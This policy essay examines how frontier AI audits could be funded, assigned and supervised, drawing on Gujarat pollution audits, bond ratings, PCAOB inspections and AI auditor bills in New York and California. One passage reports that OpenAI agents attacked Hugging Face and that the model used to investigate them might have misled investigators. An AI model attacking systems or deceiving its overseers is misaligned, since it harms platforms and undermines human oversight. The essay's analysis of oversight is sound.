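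In its guidelines, CDT says assessors should also look at incentives inside the company and need expertise in many areas, from cybersecurity to mental health. Miranda Bogen, who leads CDT's work on AI, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). CDT also warns in the guidelines that established companies could use audit rules as "regulatory moats" against new competitors, and that industry proposals focus on catastrophes and may neglect civil rights. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill. Their support may well be sincere, but it does not show whether the law is demanding.

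### Bans, lawsuits and uninvited investigators

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2023 that policy should move beyond audits to firm limits on what companies may do. An auditor might find that software for reading job candidates' emotions from their faces is equally accurate for men and women. The employer would then have a certificate for software that some people think employers should never use. The EU has banned emotion recognition at work, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. A ban works well for a use that legislators can define, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model whose ability to find security flaws helps both defenders and attackers.

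Another option is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took reasonable care. A clean audit would then be no defence, which removes the problem Edelman described. But no company could pay for the worst disasters, so Weil would add punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe. Developers would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens. This works only if smaller accidents happen first and courts can estimate how much worse they could have been.

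Outsiders can also investigate a company without its consent. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used public records to get the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The scores came from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. ProPublica checked who was charged with new crimes over the next two years and found that Black defendants were 77% more likely than comparable white defendants to receive a higher score for future violent crime. The maker replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Researchers later showed that when reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect program generally cannot meet both ProPublica's standard of fairness and the maker's.

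In 2020 users noticed that Twitter's photo-cropping software tended to favour white faces over Black ones. The company's own tests confirmed a difference, and it largely abandoned automatic cropping the next year.

Uninvited investigators choose their own questions and have no contract to lose, so they avoid the pressure that evaluators admitted to after the Hugging Face investigation. But companies can still obstruct them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on its platform, saying they had collected data without permission. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith.

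Outsiders are also limited to the systems they can access. They can send a hiring tool two applications that differ only in the name, or ask a chatbot the same question in ten languages, but they cannot examine a model that a developer uses only internally or check how well the developer guards its model weights. Uninvited investigation is therefore a good alternative to mandatory audits for products that affect the public, but a poor one for the secret risks that prompted the Illinois law.

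### What would change the critics' minds

CCIA said that before requiring audits, Illinois should settle whether qualified auditors exist, which standards they would apply, how the state would keep audits consistent and hold auditors accountable, and whether it needs to license auditors. It praised Virginia for studying these questions first. Bos would accept a mandate only after a study had shown that the auditors and standards exist or can realistically be created. California's criteria for verifiers will answer some of these questions. If trade groups still oppose mandates after these questions have good answers, legislators can reasonably conclude that lack of readiness was not their main objection.

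Critics who fear symbolic audits would need evidence of how auditors, courts and companies behave before changing their minds. Power would worry less if auditors regularly tested the safeguards themselves and sometimes gave adverse opinions. Edelman would worry less if courts rejected narrow or careless audits that companies offered as a defence. Bogen would need findings to come with some means of making companies act on them. In comments to the NTIA, a US government agency that studied AI accountability, Mozilla said that audits give more certainty only when the incentives are right and auditors have enough independence and access. Such evidence would not persuade people who want to ban a use of AI outright, because they do not object to the quality of the audit.

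These demands conflict. A precise checklist would give Bos the certainty she wants, but companies would also learn from it which papers to prepare. Giving auditors wide discretion would make paperwork less useful as a defence, but developers would have less idea of what counts as a pass. A pilot could test both concerns before 2028. A few of a developer's engineers could secretly disable one safeguard before two teams audit the developer separately. The results would show whether the teams reach the same conclusion and whether either notices the disabled safeguard.

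## Who should pay and choose the auditor

An auditor who notices a disabled safeguard still has to decide whether to report it. If the developer chose the auditor and pays the fee, a bad report could cost the auditor a client. Hiding the problem is risky too, because someone may discover it later. An auditor who cared only about money would report the problem when

*p × L > F*

Here *p* is the chance that someone exposes the omission, *L* is what exposure would cost the auditor in fines, lawsuits and lost business, and *F* is the future profit the auditor expects to lose by reporting.

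Suppose an auditor expects $5 million in future profit from a developer, and an unfavorable report makes the developer 60 percentage points more likely to hire someone else. The expected loss from reporting a problem, *F*, is $3 million. If a hidden problem has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $20 million, the expected loss from hiding it is $1 million. This is less than *F*, so the auditor doesn't report the problem.

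Suppose a public body can assign auditors at random, fix their fees in advance, or have a second team repeat one audit in five. If the second team would catch 80% of hidden problems, repeating those audits raises the chance of exposure from 5% to about 20%.

| Arrangement | Loss from reporting (*F*) | Expected loss from hiding (*p × L*) | Does the auditor report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $3 million | $1 million | No |
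| Fixed fee only | $3 million | $1 million | No |
| Random assignment only | About zero | $1 million | Yes, unless the developer offers more than $1 million on the side |
| Re-checks only | $3 million | $4 million | Yes, by a small margin |
| Assignment and re-checks | About zero | $4 million | Yes, unless the developer offers more than $4 million on the side |

A side offer could be a bribe, a consulting contract or a well-paid job. The fixed fee seems useless in the table because it affects an earlier decision about how hard to look for problems. Auditors who compete on price can save money by running fewer tests, but any problems they miss as a result go unreported.

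The bans in Illinois and California on fees that depend on the findings leave *F* almost unchanged, because the auditor's main worry is losing next year's contract. The incentives are also worse in frontier AI than in most industries, because there are so few large developers that losing one could ruin an auditor, and a small evaluator cannot lose more than it owns, however large the fine.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

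The best evidence on these remedies comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent the results to the regulator.

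The scheme's rules included sensible safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

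The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 of them came under new rules, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that re-checks happened but not when.
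4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made the same unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

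Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke. Suspiciously, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors. In Gujarat, at least, auditors could be much more truthful when honesty was in their interest, although Max Bazerman and colleagues had argued in 1997 that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat auditors were still not completely honest, since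 39% of their particle readings under the new rules fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant was only slightly over. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

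Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They cannot say which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time. A legislature that copied only the random assignment would be adopting a change that Gujarat never tested on its own.

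A second team can repeat a pollution auditor's water test with the same equipment, but nobody has an equally reliable way to re-check an AI auditor's judgement that a model would not deceive its developer. Auditors also surely need a long time to learn a frontier developer's business, and Duflo and colleagues say that assignments may have to last more than a year in such cases.

### When Standard & Poor's changed who paid

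Bond ratings provide evidence on the effect of payment alone. Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. For about four years, then, both rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's ratings of the same bonds. When investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because it expected higher fees or the issuer's credit was weaker. If S&P had become more optimistic about the economy, its ratings would probably have risen more evenly.

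Higher ratings can still be accurate. A company that pays for a rating may share more private information with the agency, and issuer-paid agencies did become better at predicting defaults relative to investor-paid ones. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the issuer-pays model because it seems to produce consistently accurate ratings, and asks whether it holds lessons for certifying the safety of new products. Access to private information is a weaker reason for having companies pay their AI auditors, because a law can give auditors that access whoever pays them.

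The model also performed far worse for packages of home loans than for ordinary corporate bonds. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so an agency risks little by annoying one of them, but a small number of banks put together most of the loan packages and brought new ones every few weeks. Duflo and colleagues cite research by John Griffin and Dragon Tang on one agency's ratings of complex debt packages. The team that monitored old ratings made more accurate judgements than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so it looks more like the market for loan packages.

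Letting issuers choose between raters can inflate ratings even when every rater is honest. Suppose three agencies each have an independent 20% chance of mistakenly rating a bond too highly. An issuer that sees all three opinions and buys the most flattering one has a 49% chance of getting an inflated rating. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which agencies would charge for their reviews up front. An agency was then paid something even if the bank chose a competitor, but the bank could still choose. An AI developer could shop for a favorable audit by asking several auditors for a preliminary view before it signs a contract.

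Readers could pay for audits instead, as investors once paid for credit ratings. But anyone can copy a published rating without paying for it, which is one common explanation for why rating agencies stopped charging investors. AI audits are likely to have the same problem, since the people a dangerous model would harm are unlikely to pay for the reports.

### The Senate's plan to assign raters

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's plan to stop issuers of loan packages from choosing the agency that gave the first credit rating. A board under the Securities and Exchange Commission would have assigned an agency to each new package, and the issuer could then have bought more ratings.

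The plan was dropped in negotiations with the House. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the idea and to act if it found action necessary. The SEC published its study in December 2012, held a public discussion the following May, and never created an assignment system. Critics had warned that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might treat an official assignment as a government endorsement. Since nobody tried the plan, its failure is better evidence about the politics of assignment than about whether assignment works.

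### How AI evaluators pay their bills

Few of the best-known AI evaluators rely on audit fees for most of their income. METR, whose staff now work inside Anthropic, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). One of its first large commitments was about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding scheme, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its other donors include large foundations, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies, including donations from employees of frontier developers.

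These rules remove the fee from the auditor's calculation, but the auditor still needs the developer to grant it access in the future. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. For an unpaid evaluator, *F* is the value of future access, which a legal right of access would reduce but no change in funding will.

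METR also uses large amounts of free model credits from the companies it studies. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the credits, worth about $400,000, used to investigate how its agents attacked Hugging Face. The investigators used one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read more than 70,000 messages between about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. METR could probably have paid for the credits itself, but a smaller group could not have afforded them. Paying would not have made the model more trustworthy. Using a rival company's model would have helped more, if OpenAI had allowed its records to be shared outside the company.

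Other evaluators get their money from investors or directly from AI developers. Vals AI, a for-profit startup that tests models on industry tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic said the work was urgent enough to justify this, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

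Donations are probably the best current way to fund audits, but they are a poor way to fund audits that the law requires, because Illinois will require them every year and a foundation may change its priorities at any time. Even after its recent fundraising, METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees.

### Pools, levies and insurers

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in 2025 that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They calculated that this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate assessors who work with only one company. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference.

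With such a pool, no assessor would depend on one client's goodwill. But the dependence might just move to the fund's managers. If membership is voluntary and one developer provides a third of the money, the managers will hesitate to assign that developer the toughest assessor. Koivula and Tlaie would ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, which is practical but does not reduce this dependence.

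If a compulsory levy funded audits, a company could not stop paying after a bad report. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a proposed ballot measure that would have charged AI companies registration fees and annual assessments to fund a state safety commission. The assessments could reach 0.5% of a company's revenue in California, so a company with $10 billion in revenue there would owe up to $50 million a year. Legislators could use the same kind of charge to pay private auditors. Bank examination fees show that a levy can fund an expensive inspectorate, although legislators would have to keep companies from lobbying the rate down.

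Insurers are attractive candidates to pay for audits because they lose money when an audit misses something. An insurer asked to cover $500 million of damage would want an honest report before setting the premium, and would have no reason to hire a lenient auditor. Koivula and Tlaie see two difficulties: AI risks, unlike car accidents, may be systemic and global, and insurers can reward good assessments only if the law makes developers liable for harm. An insurer also has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it covers, so a $50 billion disaster is no worse for it than a $500 million one if the policy pays the same amount for both.

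A public body could also choose the auditor and have the developer pay. Gujarat had enough auditors for this: 42 firms worked in the study's first year, and more of them wanted assigned plants than the researchers could accommodate. A state assigning frontier audits today might find four or five qualified groups. Some would already have worked for the developer, and others might be excluded because they know a rival's secrets. An official free to pick from such a short list could also assign a harsh auditor to a company the governor disliked, so a lottery among qualified groups would be safer.

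Gujarat paid assigned auditors more when they were accurate, which weakens Scholl's objection that assignment destroys the reward for better tests. A state could do the same, or give accurate auditors a larger share of the work, as long as it re-checked audits to measure accuracy.

### California's November report

On November 18, 2026, California's government published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered in September. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. One of them was Gillian Hadfield, whose design for a regulatory market lets companies choose their verifier.

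The report calls for mandatory independent testing throughout the training, development and use of a model, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommends that the state license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or expertise. According to CalMatters, the report recommends only that the state "consider" having officials assign evaluations, instead of letting AI companies hire the auditors. SB 813 lets the company choose its auditor.

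The report suggests a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, with the proceeds going to CalCompute, a public cloud computing project. This seems a mistake, because companies would be taxed more for buying more thorough audits. With a 10% surcharge, a company that buys a $5 million audit pays an extra $500,000, while one that buys a $1 million audit pays only $100,000. A levy on revenue could raise the same amount without giving companies a reason to buy smaller audits.

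Two other proposals might do more to encourage honesty. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast essay that supports the plan, explains that the state would see evaluators' findings without redactions and that companies would have to prove their own compliance. Officials who can read the full findings are more likely to notice an omission, which raises *p*. And if missing evidence counts against the company, an auditor helps it less by failing to look.

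None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with it on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin warns that a bill passed in the ordinary way next year would not take effect until January 2028.

### What would settle the question for AI

Frontier AI has too few companies to repeat the Gujarat trial. If six developers each made ten safety claims a year, researchers would have 60 claims a year to compare. The Gujarat trial included 473 plants, which were not enough to separate the effects of its four changes.

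Hiring software is a better place to start, because many employers use it and auditors can calculate selection rates from data. If several hundred employers took part, New York City could sort them at random into four groups. The first group would choose its own auditors, as employers do now, and the second would have auditors assigned to it. The third would choose its auditors but face random re-checks, and the fourth would have both assigned auditors and re-checks. A second team would recalculate the results from the original records for a sample from every group, and would keep its visits secret from auditors in the groups without re-checks. If re-checks alone removed most errors, the city could let employers keep choosing their auditors. If only the assigned auditors became more accurate, the case for assigning them would be much stronger than it is today.

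The results would apply only partly to frontier models, where auditors rely more on judgement. But states could re-check frontier audits without first deciding who should choose the auditor. A second team, with the same access as the first, could repeat a random fifth of the tests behind each report, and the state could publish how often the two teams disagreed. Frequent errors in the developer's favour would be a good reason to start assigning auditors. If the errors were rare, or went in both directions, the state would do better to fund the training of more auditors.

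## Whether supervision makes auditors better

Auditor oversight is the inspection and discipline of auditors by a body with authority over them. In a basic form of oversight, that body repeats a sample of an auditor's tests. A stronger overseer can also read auditors' files, question their staff and put them out of business. US financial auditing had no such overseer until 2002. The new body inspected different auditors at different times, so researchers could compare auditors who had faced inspection with others who had not.

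### How accountants lost the right to police themselves

From 1977, the large American accounting firms reviewed one another's quality controls every three years. In December 2001, the energy company Enron went bankrupt after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Within weeks, Andersen announced that its latest review, by its competitor Deloitte, had been favourable.

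In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it, including consulting. It had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners met to discuss whether Enron was too risky to keep as a client. According to a memo of the meeting, they noted that fees might reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep Enron. The next month, Andersen stopped an in-house specialist, Carl Bass, from advising on Enron after Enron complained about his objections to its accounting.

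Andersen's staff later shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, barred auditors from selling several services, such as bookkeeping and internal auditing, to the companies they audit. It also required the lead partner on an audit to change every five years and made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. If a company hires a member of the outside team that audits it as chief executive or chief financial officer, the audit firm cannot audit the company for a year.

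The Act ended self-regulation by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers, inspects and disciplines auditors and writes their standards. Fees on listed companies and brokers pay for most of its work, so audit firms cannot cut its funding. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

### How a PCAOB inspection works

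The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and most smaller ones at least every three years. PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes the steps:

1. Inspectors choose which audits to review and which parts of them. They pick some for their risk and others at random, and the firm has no say.
2. They read the audit team's working papers and interview its members.
3. If they suspect a fault, they discuss it with the firm. If they still think there is a problem, they put it in writing and the firm can reply.
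4. The board decides what goes into the report. Part I.A lists audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Other breaches of the standards go into Part I.B, and apparent breaches of the independence rules into Part I.C.
5. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls go into Part II, which stays secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

For example, an auditor might accept a company's estimate that customers will pay 95% of what they owe without checking what share they paid last year. That could be a Part I.A deficiency even if 95% turns out to be right. Inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's files but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. The public report does not name the company.

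The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) reports that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led the company to correct its accounts. The center, the audit profession's trade body, uses the figure to argue that audit deficiencies rarely mean false accounts. That is a fair reading, although when an auditor skips an important test and the accounts turn out to be correct, the result is partly luck.

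Keeping Part II secret probably makes PCAOB reports less useful for choosing an auditor. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in 2010 that companies making this choice had paid attention to the old peer reviews, which publicly judged a firm's controls, but did not seem to respond to PCAOB reports. The board publishes the criticisms in Part II when a firm fails to deal with them, as it did with two older reports in September 2026.

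### What changed when inspections began

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, provides the best evidence that investors value oversight. It measures how strongly share prices react when a company's profits differ from what investors expected. If investors trust the accounts more, the same surprise should move the price further. For example, if the price used to rise 2% when profits beat expectations by ten cents a share, and now rises 2.5%, investors would be treating the profits as more believable.

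The effect of auditor oversight is hard to isolate because Sarbanes-Oxley changed several rules at once and share prices react to many things. To isolate it, Gipper and colleagues used the fact that inspections began to affect companies at different times, depending on who audited them and when their financial year ended. They found that once a company's audits came under the new regime, investors reacted more strongly to its earnings news, and trading rose more when it filed its annual report. This shows that investors believed the accounts more, which doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were more accurate.

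Foreign companies with shares listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, would not let American inspectors in. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared the behavior of auditors in countries that allowed inspections with that of auditors in countries that blocked them. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive the coming year and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Auditors who give more unwelcome opinions are behaving as independent auditors should, although the countries may also have differed in ways other than inspection.

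Supervision can also improve auditing by driving bad auditors away. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley. The auditors who left were worse on average than those who stayed. They had more often avoided reviews and inspections, and the reviews they got were more critical. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that the company might fail. The Act was costly for small companies, and the loss of hundreds of auditors also left them with fewer to choose from.

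All three studies, using different measures, suggest that supervision helped. None of them counts the frauds that inspections prevented, which nobody can observe directly.

### The drop in deficiencies in 2025

Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* that the board's staff reviewed parts of 780 audits in 2025 and found Part I.A deficiencies in 23%, down from 38% the year before. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit about 80% of the US stock market by value, did best.

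The table adds 2023 rates from a PCAOB announcement and Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), counts "significant findings", so its row is useful for seeing the trend but not for comparing levels with the other rows.

| Share of reviewed audits with deficiencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms the PCAOB inspected | 46% | 38% | 23% |
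| Big Four US firms | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Canada, by its own regulator | 34% | 24% | 23% |

George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that auditors improved this much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's rates to between 14% and 17% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%, and he puts the odds of a drop that large by chance at about 1 in 6,000.

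Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report with the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version. In 2025 the board dated all four firms' reports the same day. In 2026 it dated two of them May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. The later dates would fit a dispute over the contents of those two reports. Kramer admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

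The improvement could also have more innocent explanations. EY attributed its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff (Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026). It had also dropped 84 audit clients between January 2023 and August 2024 to improve its work (CFO Brew, *Audit quality improved in 2024*, 2025). Some of the improvement in 2024 is probably real, since deficiencies fell in Canada that year too, but in 2025 the Canadian rate barely moved while the American rate fell by 15 percentage points. The rate for foreign members of the global networks rose from 24% to 26%, so the board had not become more lenient with everyone. That does not rule out Kramer's worry, which is about special treatment for the largest American firms.

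The board has lost some of its strength. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, according to the SEC (2026). The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY before retiring in 2019, as the SEC noted when it appointed him. In 2025 the board completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before the previous chair left in July and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026).

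Logothetis also wants inspectors to use the firms' own internal assessments to find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could, as he says, let them inspect more audits, but they would then rely more on the firms to tell them where the problems are, much as the FAA relied on Boeing.

Funding an overseer of AI auditors through a fee would protect it from the firms it inspects but not from the government above it. A state could fix the overseer's budget for several years and require it to publish how many findings its board removed and why.

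### Wirecard and the breast implants

Supervised auditors still miss very large frauds. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for about a decade. For several years, EY accepted documents from Wirecard and a trustee as proof that some of the money existed, and skipped the basic check of asking the bank directly.

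Germany had a public regulator for auditors throughout Wirecard's last years, but the doubts about the company came mainly from journalists at the Financial Times and investors betting against its shares. Under pressure from this reporting, Wirecard hired KPMG for a special review, and KPMG could not verify much of the business. The head of the audit regulator lost his job after admitting that he had traded Wirecard shares while his office was looking into EY's work. Inspectors sample a few files from each firm, so a fraud at one client can easily escape them. An overseer would catch more if it also followed up complaints and press reports about particular companies.

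Official designation does not guarantee that an auditor will detect wrongdoing, as a French case shows. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection body, had official authority to certify quality systems for medical devices throughout the EU, and it certified PIP's from 1997. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its staff hid the evidence beforehand. French government inspectors found the silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then several hundred thousand women worldwide had the implants.

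TÜV Rheinland had mostly done what the rules required. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, though it had to act on signs that something was wrong. The EU now requires a surprise visit at least once every five years. An overseer that checked only whether TÜV Rheinland followed its procedures would probably have been satisfied with its work at PIP.

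### Who certifies the AI certifiers

AI has a similar chain of certificates. A company can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The certifier may hold accreditation from a national body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States. Accreditors examine the certifier's files and watch some of its audits in person, and accreditors from different countries review each other.

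ISO/IEC 42006, which came out in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers in this chain, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. It builds on general rules that bar certifiers from certifying a management system they recently helped a client set up. Certifiers were issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Anthropic, for example, announced its certificate in January 2025, from a certifier that ANAB had accredited.

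This is real supervision, but the company pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditor. Each EU country has a single national accreditor, which may not compete for customers, but the United States has several, so a certifier that finds one too strict can look for another. The certificate covers the company's system for managing AI, just as TÜV Rheinland's certificate covered PIP's quality system. An accreditor watching the audit would check whether the auditor reviewed that system properly, and it's possible that neither would ever test a model.

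Most AI auditing happens outside this chain. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini listed 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to auditing algorithms, surveyed 152 people anonymously and interviewed ten leaders in the field. The paper recommended formal evaluation of auditors, but suggested accreditation only as a possibility. This caution is sensible. A licence could keep out incompetent consultants, but if the law required one of everyone who tests AI, it could also stop journalists and academics from investigating companies without the companies' consent.

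### New York's bill and California's registry

In May 2026 Andrew Gounardes, a New York state senator, introduced a bill that would require large frontier developers to hire an outside verifier every year. Until the end of 2028, New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would let developers choose any verifier that has no financial tie to them. From January 2029 they would have to choose one accredited by the state. To qualify, a verifier would have to show technical expertise in frontier AI safety, knowledge of corporate compliance and an ability to deal with conflicts of interest. The state could revoke accreditation and make verifiers' employees wait before taking a job with a developer.

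The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary of its report. State officials could read the full report, so they could notice when a summary was more favorable. The bill does not require officials to inspect verifiers' files, but they could probably add inspections under their power to protect the quality of the work.

California's registry of AI auditors is a weaker system, but it is already law. AB 1405 requires the state to open it by January 1, 2029. After that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of a company's AI controls for compliance with state law without registering. Auditors must describe themselves and list any accreditations they hold and the standards they use. They don't have to pass a test, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

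| | PCAOB | New York bill | California registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence check before entry | Relies mainly on accountants' licences | Yes, from 2029 | None |
| Routine inspection of finished audits | Usually every one to three years | Possible but not required | None |
| Taking a job with the auditee | One-year limit for certain senior roles | State may set a waiting period | Allowed once the audit is over |
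| Main sanctions | Fines or a ban on auditing listed companies | Loss of accreditation | Removal from the registry and referral for prosecution or other enforcement |

The California agency can investigate when somebody reports misconduct, and the Act protects auditors' employees who do so. This is useful because a junior member of an audit team may be the only person who knows that nobody ran the tests. But an honest auditor who is bad at the job may never attract a complaint. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, but no official has a duty to read it.

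The final Act dropped the 2025 version's requirement that auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a developer they had audited. The ban on seeking, negotiating for or accepting such a job now applies only to individuals while they are working on the audit. An auditor could sign a clean report and apply to the developer a few days later. Someone who had hoped for the job during the audit might be breaking the Act's general rule on independence, but this would be very hard to prove.

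A narrower limit on moving from auditee to auditor remains. People who worked for the auditee in the previous 12 months may not audit it if they had significant responsibility for the matters under review.

In a field this small, a long ban on taking jobs with developers would make auditors harder to recruit. Developers pay very well, and some engineers would refuse to become auditors if they had to give up a year of that work later. But an auditor who hopes to join a developer has the same reason to be lenient as one who hopes to keep it as a client. A six-month wait for the people who lead an audit would have been a reasonable compromise. The agency can still add its own professional standards, and might be able to use them to restore a waiting period.

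Such a rule might not bind accountants. The Act treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its independence rules, including any the agency adds, if they follow their profession's standards. They can also use their profession's reporting standards instead of the Act's list of what a report must contain, provided they cover the same subjects. If the agency concludes that an accountant in good standing has broken the Act, the state accountancy board investigates.

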